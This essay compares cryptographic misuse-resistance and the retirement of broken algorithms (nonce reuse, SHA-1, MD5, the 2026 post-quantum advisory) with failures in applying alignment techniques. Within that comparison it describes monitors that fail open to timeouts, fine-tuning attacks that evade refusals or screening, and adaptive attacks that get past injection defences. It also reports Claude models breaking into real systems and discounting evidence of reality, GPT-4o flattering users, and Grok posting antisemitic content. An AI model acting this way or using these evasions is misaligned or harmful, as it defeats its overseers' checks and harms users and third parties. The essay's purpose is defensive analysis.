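AES-GCM, the combined algorithm that replaced the error-prone arrangements in TLS, depends on a nonce. The sender attaches a counter to the nonce, encrypts the result with AES for each value of the counter, and so produces a stream of random-looking bits, S. The ciphertext is the message XORed with S, which means flipping each bit of the message where S has a 1. If the sender uses the same nonce for messages M1 and M2, the stream is the same both times, and an eavesdropper can combine the two ciphertexts:

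C1 ⊕ C2 = (M1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (M2 ⊕ S) = M1 ⊕ M2

The secret stream has dropped out. Anyone who can guess one message can now read the other.

The attacker can also learn to forge messages. For a message one block long, the authentication tag is

T = C·H² + L·H + E

where C is the encrypted block, L encodes the length, H is a secret authentication key and E is a mask that depends on the nonce. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field in which adding anything to itself gives zero. Two messages with the same nonce have the same mask, so adding their tags removes it:

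T1 + T2 = (C1 + C2)·H² + (L1 + L2)·H

The attacker has seen everything in this equation except H, so they can solve for it. With H, the attacker can alter messages on the connection and give them valid tags. The cryptographer Antoine Joux pointed this out to NIST while it was standardizing GCM.

In January 2016, Böck, Zauner and colleagues scanned the internet and found 184 encrypted web servers that repeated a nonce (*Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, 2016). Several belonged to financial institutions, including Visa. Twenty-three of the 184 servers always used a nonce of zero.

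More than 70,000 other servers seemed to choose theirs at random. The part of the nonce that changes in TLS 1.2 has 64 bits, so the chance of a repeat after q messages is about

1 − e^(−q²/2^65)

which reaches 39% at 2^32 messages. Few connections carry that much data, but a simple counter would have avoided the risk altogether. The standard requires every nonce to be different and barely explains how to achieve this. Böck's slides for a talk, *GCM nonce reuse bugs as an example of easy to misuse crypto*, call it a "bad spec".

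### How AES-GCM-SIV limits the damage

Rogaway and Shrimpton (2007), in *Deterministic Authenticated-Encryption*, set out a method that makes a repeated nonce nearly harmless. It computes the starting value for encryption, called the synthetic initialization vector or SIV, from the message itself. Gueron, Langley and Lindell (2019), in *AES-GCM-SIV*, specify a version built from much the same operations as AES-GCM:

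1. The sender uses the main key and the nonce to derive two new keys, one for authentication and one for encryption.
2. The sender hashes the message with the authentication key, XORs the nonce into the result and encrypts that with AES. The output is the tag.
3. The sender encrypts the message with a stream that starts from the tag.

If the sender now repeats a nonce with a different message, the tag will almost certainly be different, and so will the stream. Combining the two ciphertexts therefore no longer cancels the stream and exposes information about the messages. The authentication key also stays secret, because AES encrypts the hash before anyone sees it. An eavesdropper learns something only if the sender repeats both the nonce and the message, because the identical ciphertexts show that the message was repeated. Any method that uses no fresh randomness leaks at least this much.

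This resistance to misuse makes encryption slower, because the sender has to hash the whole message before encrypting the first block, whereas AES-GCM can hash and encrypt at the same time. Gueron, Langley and Lindell measured 0.98 processor cycles per byte for encrypting an 8-kilobyte message on an Intel processor, compared with 0.66 for AES-GCM. Decryption took 0.69 cycles per byte, against 0.65 for AES-GCM. For 16-byte messages, encryption took about twice as long as with AES-GCM and decryption about two and a half times as long.

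The design also makes a different mistake easier, because the receiver has to decrypt the message before checking the tag. A programmer whose device is short of memory may be tempted to pass on unauthenticated text. Gueron and colleagues forbid this in the specification, but the same kind of rule failed to prevent repeated nonces. They also advise against deliberately using a fixed nonce, because it would reveal when a message is repeated.

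### Simpler libraries

A library can make cryptographic choices so that programmers don't have to. NaCl, a library by Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Peter Schwabe, has one function that both encrypts and authenticates a message, using algorithms its designers picked. The programmer still supplies a nonce, but it has 192 bits, so a random one is safe. After 2^32 messages, the chance of a repeat is about 2^-129. Tink, which Google announced in 2018, goes further by choosing the nonce itself. Its standard encryption function takes only a message and optional extra data.

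In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested whether such libraries help. They gave 256 Python developers short tasks, such as generating a key and encrypting data, and assigned each developer one of five libraries. Three of the libraries, including a Python version of NaCl, were promoted as easy to use. They asked the developers to imagine writing an app for volunteers who collect sensitive information in dangerous places.

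Developers tended to write more secure code with simpler libraries, because those libraries left fewer bad choices open. But whether the code worked depended more on good documentation and examples. Developers rated PyCrypto, which is complicated but fairly well documented, as significantly more usable than Keyczar, which is simple but poorly documented. They also had trouble with tasks that some libraries barely supported, such as storing a key safely. About 20% of the working solutions were insecure even though their developers believed they were secure.

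These volunteers knew that security mattered, so results in everyday programming may well be worse. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid studied questions that developers had asked online about seven libraries, including NaCl, and found related problems, including missing documentation and confusing interfaces.

### Mistakes in applying alignment techniques

Nobody can calculate percentages like these for alignment techniques, because there is no public list of implementation mistakes and reporting by companies is mostly voluntary. However, several developers have described their own errors in some detail.

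In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and co-authors at OpenAI were training a language model on human preferences when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever people liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to anything sexually explicit, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

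A test could have caught this in seconds by running a single training step on one good answer and one bad one, then checking that the good answer had become more likely. Ziegler and co-authors suggested a human safeguard instead, modeled on the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the line.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes early versions that obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. They would, for example, help plan terrorist attacks. Anthropic had prepared a dataset to prevent this but accidentally left it out of training. A program that checked the loaded data against a list of required datasets would have caught the omission before training began. Instead, tests of the model's behavior revealed the problem before release, and Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed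 it.

Behavioral tests are much less likely to reveal that a developer graded a model's reasoning during training. Such grading can teach the model to hide its intentions from a monitor. In 2026 Anthropic reported that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some of its training runs, though it reported no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative.

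The developer can also test for this easily, by replacing the reasoning with unrelated text, leaving the answer unchanged and confirming that the reward stays the same. The test has to cover every training environment, since each may have its own reward code.

The misconfigured cybersecurity tests of 2026 were a failure of containment. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A script inside the test environment could have prevented the damage by trying to reach a few public websites before each run and canceling the run if any responded. The script would not have fixed the models' behavior, which Anthropic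 judged misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A checklist would not have been enough for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release. It explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

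None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Researchers had published such tests by 2023, so a suite that included them would probably have caught the problem. crypt_blowfish likewise passed its tests because they didn't include a case that exposed its bug. OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the measurements look good.

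The last case involves a model's instructions rather than its training. On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the code that feeds the model, which restored outdated instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions encouraged Grok to offend people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. Testing Grok on a saved set of hostile posts after every change to its instructions would probably have exposed the problem.

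But xAI had already promised to prevent employees from changing Grok's instructions without review, after an unauthorized change in May 2025 made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A check like this is most reliable when the software cannot run until the check has been done.

### Training code with safe defaults

The sign error, the missing dataset and the graded reasoning resemble a repeated nonce because the developers knew what was supposed to happen, but nothing in the software enforced it. A misuse-resistant training library would run the checks automatically. Before training began, it would score a few pairs of good and bad answers and stop if the reward model or the code around it scored the bad ones higher. It would also stop if a required dataset was missing.

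A library could easily keep reward code from reading a model's reasoning. Chat products already separate the reasoning from the answer, so the library could pass only the answer to the reward code. Some developers want the reasoning for legitimate purposes. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its R1 model for keeping its reasoning in one language. Such developers could request the reasoning through a function with an alarming name. Tink similarly puts "insecure" in the names of its functions for reading raw secret keys, which makes them easy for a reviewer to find.

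Common tools have not worked this way. In 2025 TRL, a popular open-source training library from Hugging Face, passed a model's whole output to the reward function, including any reasoning in the text. In its widely used GRPO trainer, the penalty for moving away from the original model was off by default. That default had a practical reason, because the penalty requires keeping a second model in memory, and the Java library's choice of ECB probably had one too.

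These defaults would prevent mistakes, whereas AES-GCM-SIV limits the damage when one happens. The closest equivalent in training is to stop at fixed intervals and continue only after a sample of the model's answers passes a human review or a separate test. If the reward had the wrong sign, the developer would lose a few hours of computing and could return to the last approved version. Unlike the designers of AES-GCM-SIV, the developer couldn't prove how much harm might go unnoticed between stops, because that depends on how good the inspection is.

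### Monitors that fail closed

When Durumeric and colleagues measured Heartbleed, their scanner marked every server as safe until a test showed otherwise. Servers stayed marked as safe if the test timed out, which made between 6.5% and 10.5% of results wrong. Starting with "unknown" would have prevented this.

A monitor can have the same flaw. If it crashes or takes too long, the surrounding software must either let the message through (fail open) or hold it back (fail closed). If the software fails open, an attacker who can make the monitor time out, perhaps with an extremely long message, no longer has to fool it. OpenAI's Guardrails library, released in October 2025, failed open unless the developer turned on a stricter setting. In OpenAI's separate toolkit for building agents, checks on the user's input ran alongside the agent by default, so the agent could use a tool before a check stopped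 it.

Failing closed makes a system less reliable. If a monitor fails to answer one request in 1,000, a system that fails closed will refuse 0.1% of harmless requests for that reason alone, twice the share that Constitutional Classifiers++ refuses by mistake. Retrying helps if the failures are independent, since two in a row would happen only once in a million requests. Browser makers faced a similar choice about what to do when a check for a revoked certificate failed. They mostly let the connection proceed, because refusing would have cut users off from too many working sites.

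A reasonable default would fail closed for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting files, blocking them whenever the monitor fails, and let a developer loosen the rule for ordinary chat. The monitor also needs regular testing once deployed. Antivirus programs recognize a harmless standard file, the EICAR test file, so that users can confirm the software is running. A standard for monitors could likewise define a test phrase that every approved product must block. This test would catch a monitor that someone had disconnected or misconfigured, but it would not measure how well the monitor handles real attacks.

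### Fine-tuning services

Since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, the safest service would protect them during training, test them afterward and withhold the model if they had become much weaker. OpenAI does part of this by screening customers' training data and running safety tests on the finished model before the customer can use it.

The 2024 study in which Qi and co-authors traced refusals to the first few words of an answer also tested a fine-tuning objective that makes those words hard to alter, which is closer to misuse resistance in the cryptographic sense. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, a Llama 2 model complied with about 5% of harmful test requests, compared with about 89% under the ordinary objective. Because the model still learned harmless tasks about as well, a fine-tuning service could make this objective the default without most customers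 noticing.

A well-designed service can protect a hospital from its own mistakes when it fine-tunes a model on billing records, but it will do much less against a customer who wants a harmful model. In 2025 Joshua Kazdan and co-authors trained models to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, which got around defenses that protect the start of an answer. Danny Halawi and co-authors had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4 to read and write in a code, using harmless-looking data that passed the screening. The model then followed 99% of harmful requests written in the code but behaved normally when a tester wrote in plain English.

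### Keeping instructions apart from data

Database programmers have solved the problem of user input being treated as commands, but AI developers still have it. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a user typed, the user can type a command of their own. The standard remedy is to send the command first, with placeholders for the user's text, and supply that text separately. The database will not execute that text, even if the programmer forgets to check it.

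Most chat models have a similar-looking interface, which labels each piece of text as coming from the developer, the user or an outside tool. In 2024 Eric Wallace and co-authors at OpenAI trained a model to give the developer's instructions priority. StruQ and MetaSecAlign also use separate channels for instructions and data. But a model reads all the text together and treats the channels differently only because it was trained to. That training helps against known attacks, but adaptive attacks got past MetaSecAlign almost every time.

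CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program before the model sees outside text, is much closer to the database remedy. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, a considerably larger overhead than AES-GCM-SIV's extra pass over the message.

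Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules about where data may go. If the rules are too loose, an attacker can still get a document sent to the wrong person. If they are too strict, CaMeL keeps asking the user for permission, and its designers warn that users who see too many requests will start approving them without reading them.

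## How cryptography retires broken algorithms

The proposal's last premise is that users will have a replacement for a broken technique and can switch to it in time. Cryptographers have found it much harder to get users to switch than to provide a replacement, which they have usually had ready. NIST published AES more than three years before it withdrew DES, and SHA-2 was already a standard when researchers found the first serious weakness in SHA-1.

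### NIST's four status terms

Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, define the labels NIST gives to its algorithms:

- **Acceptable.** The algorithm is safe to use, with no known security risk if users follow the guidance.
- **Deprecated.** People may still use it, but they must accept some risk.
- **Disallowed.** Nobody may use it to protect anything new.
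- **Legacy use.** People may use it only on information that already has its protection, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

One algorithm can have two labels because its status depends on the key length and the purpose. Triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, is a typical case. In 2017, NIST announced a plan to retire it. In 2019, Barker and Roginsky listed encryption with its three-key version as deprecated through 2023 and disallowed afterward. They classified decryption as legacy use, with no end date, since people may need to open old archives for decades.

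While Triple DES was deprecated, only existing applications could encrypt with it, and only up to 2^20 blocks (8 megabytes) under one set of keys. Its blocks have just 64 bits, so the chance that two encrypted blocks match grows with the number of blocks in the same way that the chance of a repeat grows among random nonces in AES-GCM. The chance is about one in 34 million at 8 megabytes and 39% at 32 gigabytes. In CBC mode, a match reveals the XOR of two message blocks. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used such a match to recover a login cookie after recording about 785 gigabytes of traffic in less than two days.

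"Legacy use" can sound safer than it is. In a draft revision, Barker and Roginsky (2024) point out that a ban on decrypting old files would achieve little, because someone who copied a file years ago can attack it even if its owner never opens it again. They want software to treat such data as no better protected than plain text, and to show users the difference between it and securely encrypted data.

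Even the federal agencies that NIST's standards bind decide for themselves whether the risk of a deprecated algorithm is tolerable.

### Five retirements

| Algorithm | First published weakness | First practical attack | Formal withdrawal | Still in use afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 (key too short) | 1997–98 | 2005 | An option in Windows networks until 2025 |
| Triple DES | 1981 (two-key version) | 2016 | Disallowed for new encryption after 2023 | Bank cards and cash machines |
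| MD5 | 1993 | 2004 | 2011, by the IETF, for signatures | RADIUS, a network login protocol |
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | Disallowed for most new signatures after 2013 and for everything after 2030 | Payment terminals, software version control |
| RC4 | 1995 | 2001 (Wi-Fi) | 2015, by the IETF, for TLS | Windows logins |

In every case, users had at least six years, and usually more than ten, between the first published weakness and the first practical attack, but they mostly wasted that time. SHA-1 signatures are the only entry that a standards body disallowed before a practical attack existed. The other withdrawals came seven to fourteen years after the first practical attack.

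RC4, a fast stream cipher, became more popular after its first practical break. Researchers published attacks on CBC mode in TLS in 2011 and 2013, and many websites switched to RC4 because it wasn't vulnerable to them. By early 2013 it protected about half of all TLS traffic. Then AlFardan, Bernstein, Paterson and two co-authors showed that RC4 leaked parts of that traffic too. AES-GCM was already standardized and would have been a much better choice, but websites couldn't rely on it because it required TLS 1.2, which few browsers supported at the time.

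RC4 also survived for years in the system that logs people in to Windows networks. In September 2025 Senator Ron Wyden blamed Microsoft's continued support for it, in part, for a 2024 ransomware attack on the hospital chain Ascension, which exposed the records of about 5.6 million people. Microsoft announced that December that it would turn RC4 off by default by mid-2026, about 25 years after the first practical attack. (The attackers were really exploiting the weak way in which this system turns a password into an RC4 key, but turning RC4 off fixes that as well.)

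### SHA-1 from 2005 to 2030

SHA-1, which the NSA designed and NIST published in 1995, produces a 160-bit fingerprint. Finding two inputs with the same fingerprint by trial and error takes about 2^80 steps. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a method that needed only 2^69, or about 2,000 times fewer. That was still more computation than anyone could carry out, but the result clearly threatened digital signatures, because a signer signs a document's fingerprint and the signature is equally valid for any other document with the same fingerprint.

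NIST responded fairly quickly, telling federal agencies in 2006 to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and by the end of 2010 at the latest. This was part of a wider plan to retire everything with a security level of only 80 bits. Roginsky and Vassilev (2015) date that plan to 2005. When the deadline came, NIST extended it by three years. In February 2014, after the second deadline had passed, the internet research company Netcraft noticed that NIST's website was using a SHA-1 certificate issued the previous month.

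Cryptographers could predict when attacks on SHA-1 would become affordable. In 2012 Jesse Walker of Intel estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $2.8 million that year, $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018, as computing became cheaper. In 2013 Microsoft announced that Windows would reject websites' SHA-1 certificates from 2017. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would begin warning about them within months, starting with those that expired latest, so site owners came under pressure well before anyone lost access to their sites.

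The move away from SHA-1 still had setbacks. In January 2016 Mozilla's Firefox browser began to reject newly issued SHA-1 certificates, which cut off people whose antivirus software or office firewall intercepted their connections and re-signed them with SHA-1. Mozilla had to reverse the change temporarily. The next month it let the certificate company Symantec issue new SHA-1 certificates to the payment processor Worldpay, which had more than 10,000 card terminals that couldn't handle anything newer. But by October 2016 only 0.8% of Firefox's encrypted connections used SHA-1, down from 3.5% in May, and Chrome dropped support for it in late January 2017.

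Four weeks later, Marc Stevens and co-authors at the Dutch research institute CWI and Google published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The attack took about 2^63 steps, equivalent to 6,500 years on a single processor plus 110 years on a single graphics card. They estimated that renting the machines for the main part of the attack would have cost between $110,000 and $560,000, which was close to Walker's forecast.

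Browsers had moved off SHA-1 just in time, but other software had not. Someone added both colliding PDFs to the code repository of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, to test how WebKit handled them. This broke the repository because its version-control system, Subversion, relied on SHA-1 to recognize duplicate files.

In 2020 Leurent and Thomas Peyrin made a more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins. They used it to forge an identity in PGP, an email encryption system, and put the cost at about $45,000.

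NIST announced in December 2022 that it would retire SHA-1 completely by December 31, 2030, and that after that date federal agencies could not buy products that still used it. That deadline is nearly 26 years after the first attack. The delay is partly justified, because some uses of SHA-1, such as the authentication code HMAC, don't depend on collisions being hard to find. Signatures do depend on it, and for them the first deadline of 2010 was reasonable, but the web missed it by six years.

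### MD5, the rogue certificate and Flame

Attackers exploited the delay in replacing MD5, an older hash function. When Wang and co-authors published MD5 collisions in 2004, the colliding inputs looked like gibberish, and many companies saw no urgent need to replace it. In 2007 Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how an attacker could choose the beginnings of two files and then make the files collide.

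By then several certificate authorities still signed with MD5. A certificate authority (CA) is a company that vouches for who runs a website. Browsers accept a certificate from any CA on their list, and from any new CA that a listed one has vouched for. In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Stevens and five others exploited this:

1. They predicted the serial number and time stamp that a CA called RapidSSL would put on its next certificates. This was possible because RapidSSL numbered them in order and issued each one six seconds after the request.
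2. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint. One was for an ordinary website, and the other made its holder a CA. A cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 consoles found the collision in a day or two.
3. They bought the ordinary certificate at the right moment. On three attempts they got the wrong number or time, and the fourth worked.
4. They copied RapidSSL's signature onto the other certificate.

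The researchers could have used their certificate to impersonate any secure website to nearly any browser, but they had given it an expiry date in 2004 to keep it harmless. VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, had put off replacing MD5 for four years. It stopped signing new RapidSSL certificates with MD5 within hours of the announcement on December 30, 2008.

The people behind Flame, an espionage program that security companies discovered in May 2012, did the same thing in a real attack. Flame spread through office networks, mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, by posing as an update from Microsoft. This required Microsoft's signature, which Flame's makers obtained from a minor Microsoft service that issued licenses for remote-desktop software and still used MD5. Their certificate dated from February 2010, 14 months after the public demonstration. Microsoft had been retiring MD5 elsewhere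 and seems to have overlooked this service.

Stevens found that the makers of the Flame malware had used an unpublished collision method, so they probably had their own capable cryptanalysts. When an attack becomes public, a well-funded government may already have a better one.

### Why retirements run late

The most sympathetic reason to keep supporting a broken algorithm is that some old devices can't use its replacement. In late 2015, Facebook's security chief estimated that 3% to 7% of browsers in use couldn't handle SHA-1's successor. Cloudflare, which delivers web traffic for other companies, estimated that this affected about 37 million people. Many of them had old phones and lived in poor or repressive countries, and their immediate alternative to weak encryption was no encryption.

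Compatibility is a wider problem because both ends of a connection must support the same algorithm. A website that drops an old algorithm loses visitors with old browsers, and a browser that drops it can't open old websites, so each side keeps the old algorithm until the other has upgraded.

But keeping an old algorithm as a fallback also endangers people whose software supports a better one, because an attacker may be able to force both sides of a connection to use the old one, as in POODLE. FREAK, another downgrade attack from 2015, used an option left over from the 1990s, when US export rules limited foreign customers to 512-bit RSA keys. Those rules had ended some fifteen years earlier, but about a third of encrypted websites still offered such keys on request, and several browsers had a bug that made them accept one they hadn't requested. Researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's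 public website. Breaking a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing.

Many organizations also don't know where their cryptography is. It may be in a printer, a database driver or a program whose author left years ago. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advice of December 2026 includes making an inventory of public-key algorithms and dealing with equipment that nobody can update. In 2024 the White House estimated that migrating federal civilian systems to quantum-resistant algorithms would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years.

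Finally, often no institution has the authority to withdraw an algorithm everywhere. MD5 and RC4 were never NIST standards, and the IETF could act only for its own protocols. Delay also puts other people at risk. When RapidSSL kept signing certificates with MD5, it endangered every site on the web, including those that had bought certificates from more careful companies.

### Agility and the case against it

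Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace one algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Barker and Roginsky encourage everyone to plan for it. Systems usually provide it through negotiation. In TLS, for example, the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one.

The case against agility is that the choice itself gives attackers something to attack. If they can influence it, then

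security of the connection = security of the weakest option both sides accept

so adding a strong option changes nothing until someone removes the weak ones. TLS tries to prevent interference by having both sides compare a summary of the negotiation at the end. But they protect the summary with the keys they have just agreed on. In the Logjam attack, also from 2015, researchers spent a week on advance computation for one widely shared prime number. They could then break a weak 512-bit key exchange in about a minute, which in some cases was fast enough to forge the summary as well.

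JSON Web Tokens, which many websites use to remember who has logged in, took flexibility further by having each token specify the algorithm for checking its own signature. One of the permitted values was "none". In 2015 Tim McLean reported that several libraries accepted unsigned tokens that specified "none", so an attacker could log in as any user.

Jason Donenfeld designed the private-network software WireGuard to avoid such problems. It has one fixed set of algorithms and no negotiation, so if one algorithm fails, everyone has to install a new version. This suits a company that controls both ends of its connections, but it would be hard on the web, where billions of browsers and millions of servers can't all change on the same day.

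The designers of TLS 1.3, released in 2018, took a middle course. They cut the list of cipher combinations from more than 300 to five and dropped nearly everything with a known weakness. Adam Langley, then at Google, had argued that a protocol should have only one mechanism for extension and that it should be used regularly, because options that nobody uses stop working. Chrome now adds meaningless algorithm names to its list at random, so that a server that can't handle unfamiliar names fails immediately rather than years later, when a new algorithm arrives.

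Critics of cryptographic agility have a strong case against supporting many algorithms at once, but a much weaker case against being able to change algorithms. A system with one current algorithm, one successor and a date for removing the old one gets most of the benefit of agility. The date matters most, because the FREAK and POODLE attacks both relied on options that should have been removed more than a decade earlier.

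### The post-quantum schedule

The largest retirement so far concerns RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect nearly all web traffic. A method that Peter Shor published in 1994 would break both on a large quantum computer. Nobody has such a machine, but attackers can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem in a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to migrate and z the years until someone can break the old algorithm. An organization is already too late if

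x + y > z

A hospital that wants records to stay secret for 20 years and needs five years to migrate must start 25 years before its encryption can be broken. This is also why replacing key exchange is more urgent than replacing signatures. Attackers can record messages now and decrypt them later, whereas forging a signature is useful only while people still rely on the old algorithm.

In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to deprecate weaker versions of the old algorithms, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, after 2030 and to disallow all versions after 2035 (summarized in Regenscheid, 2026). NIST had earlier planned to disallow the weaker versions from 2031, but decided to let organizations keep using them while they migrated.

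NIST released the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) on October 27 (NIST, 2026). According to Ivezic (*NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives 2035 as the last year for any use of quantum-vulnerable algorithms under NIST's standards, with earlier federal milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. NIST's report also supports an executive order that directs agencies to migrate their most sensitive systems first.

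This schedule was out of date after five weeks. On December 3, NIST (2026) urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration and called for reassessing how long the old algorithms would remain adequate. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a more aggressive timetable soon.

### The warning of December 2026

NIST was reacting to the NSA, which had told the operators of national security systems the day before, December 2, to speed up their migration immediately. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, the NSA explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, Amazon,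 Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a further statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies say that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices, which some early news coverage had linked to the warning. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Both now plan to migrate their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years later.

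The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA briefed, has confirmed part of this. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery is new and valid. The center adds that the discovery concerns algorithms currently in use.

Nobody has officially said which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem is elliptic curves of about 256 bits, including P-256, a NIST curve widely used on the web. The best public attack on such a curve takes about 2^128 steps. The NSA tells operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and it still accepts P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, also concludes that the attack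 runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mention no breakthrough in quantum hardware.

The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency had already stopped approving P-256 for classified systems in 2015. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Soghoian notes that Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, so the attack may not be practical. Google also chose P-256, rather than RSA or P-384, for its first deadline. Valsorda is probably right about P-256. We don't know how many steps the attack takes, whether it could extend to RSA, or whether another country has also found it.

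The lack of detail caused some confusion. According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been at a briefing, wrote "Do not ignore this" and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcement.

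Soghoian, a privacy researcher, worries that a rushed migration will be expensive and take important systems down. Organizations must also rely heavily on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust after Dual EC. The experts who have seen the findings can't discuss them, so the owner of a power grid has to decide how much to spend based on a press release. When SHA-1 weakened, anyone could compare the 2^69 operations the attack required with the 2^80 required by brute force, and plan accordingly.

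Anthropic and OpenAI reply that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that other countries' laboratories may find them too. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for HAWK, because nobody relied on HAWK. But outsiders worked out Google's secret quantum attack in about two months, and defenders shouldn't count on having much longer this time.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice to switch to post-quantum algorithms because they are relatively new and cryptographers have studied them far less. A common answer is a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, as Bernstein recommends. Valsorda points out that the NSA used to discourage hybrids but now permits one for the sake of speed. If the elliptic curve has weakened, though, the hybrid depends mostly on the newer algorithm.

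### How browsers force a change

On December 3, Google's Chrome team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, the browser would stop trusting CA keys that use P-256. Visitors to sites whose certificates depend on such keys will see a full-page warning. Site owners got 102 days' notice, whereas Chrome took more than two years from announcement to removal for SHA-1.

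Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that operators need to check the certificate authority (CA) keys in their certificate chain and get a replacement certificate if any of them uses P-256. Google encourages but does not require them to change their own server's key. Starting with CAs makes sense, since a forger with one CA's key can impersonate any site, as the rogue certificate of 2008 showed. The replacement does not have to be quantum-resistant, and Chrome expects to support a new kind of certificate for that in early 2027.

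Fourteen weeks is feasible partly because of earlier work on agility. When Google announced the end of SHA-1, certificates could last up to five years. Since March 2026, industry rules have limited new certificates to 200 days, and many sites renew them automatically. Many of the affected certificates would therefore have needed replacing by the deadline anyway.

NIST could not have set such a deadline for the web, because private companies may ignore its standards. Google can set one without anyone's consent, because Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of web browsing and updates itself, so a rule in its code reaches most web users within weeks. A CA can sell few certificates if Chrome rejects them. The CA therefore suffers if it doesn't make the change, which was not true of RapidSSL when it kept using MD5.

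Browser makers are unelected and can misjudge this power, as Mozilla did in January 2016. Their power is also limited to the web. Google can't force a change in a bank's internal network or protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Some electricity meters and cars check their software updates with an elliptic-curve key that the manufacturer built permanently into a chip. If that curve fails, the owner may have to replace the chip.

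## What retiring an alignment technique would require

Retiring an alignment technique requires evidence that triggers its deprecation, a replacement, a way to find out who uses it, and someone able to enforce a deadline. Google could give site owners 14 weeks to stop relying on P-256 because all four were in place: it had a reason to act, a replacement was available, anyone can read from a certificate which curve it uses, and Chrome can enforce the deadline. AI companies already withdraw tests, models and promises, but none of these withdrawals has met all four requirements.

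### What evidence should count

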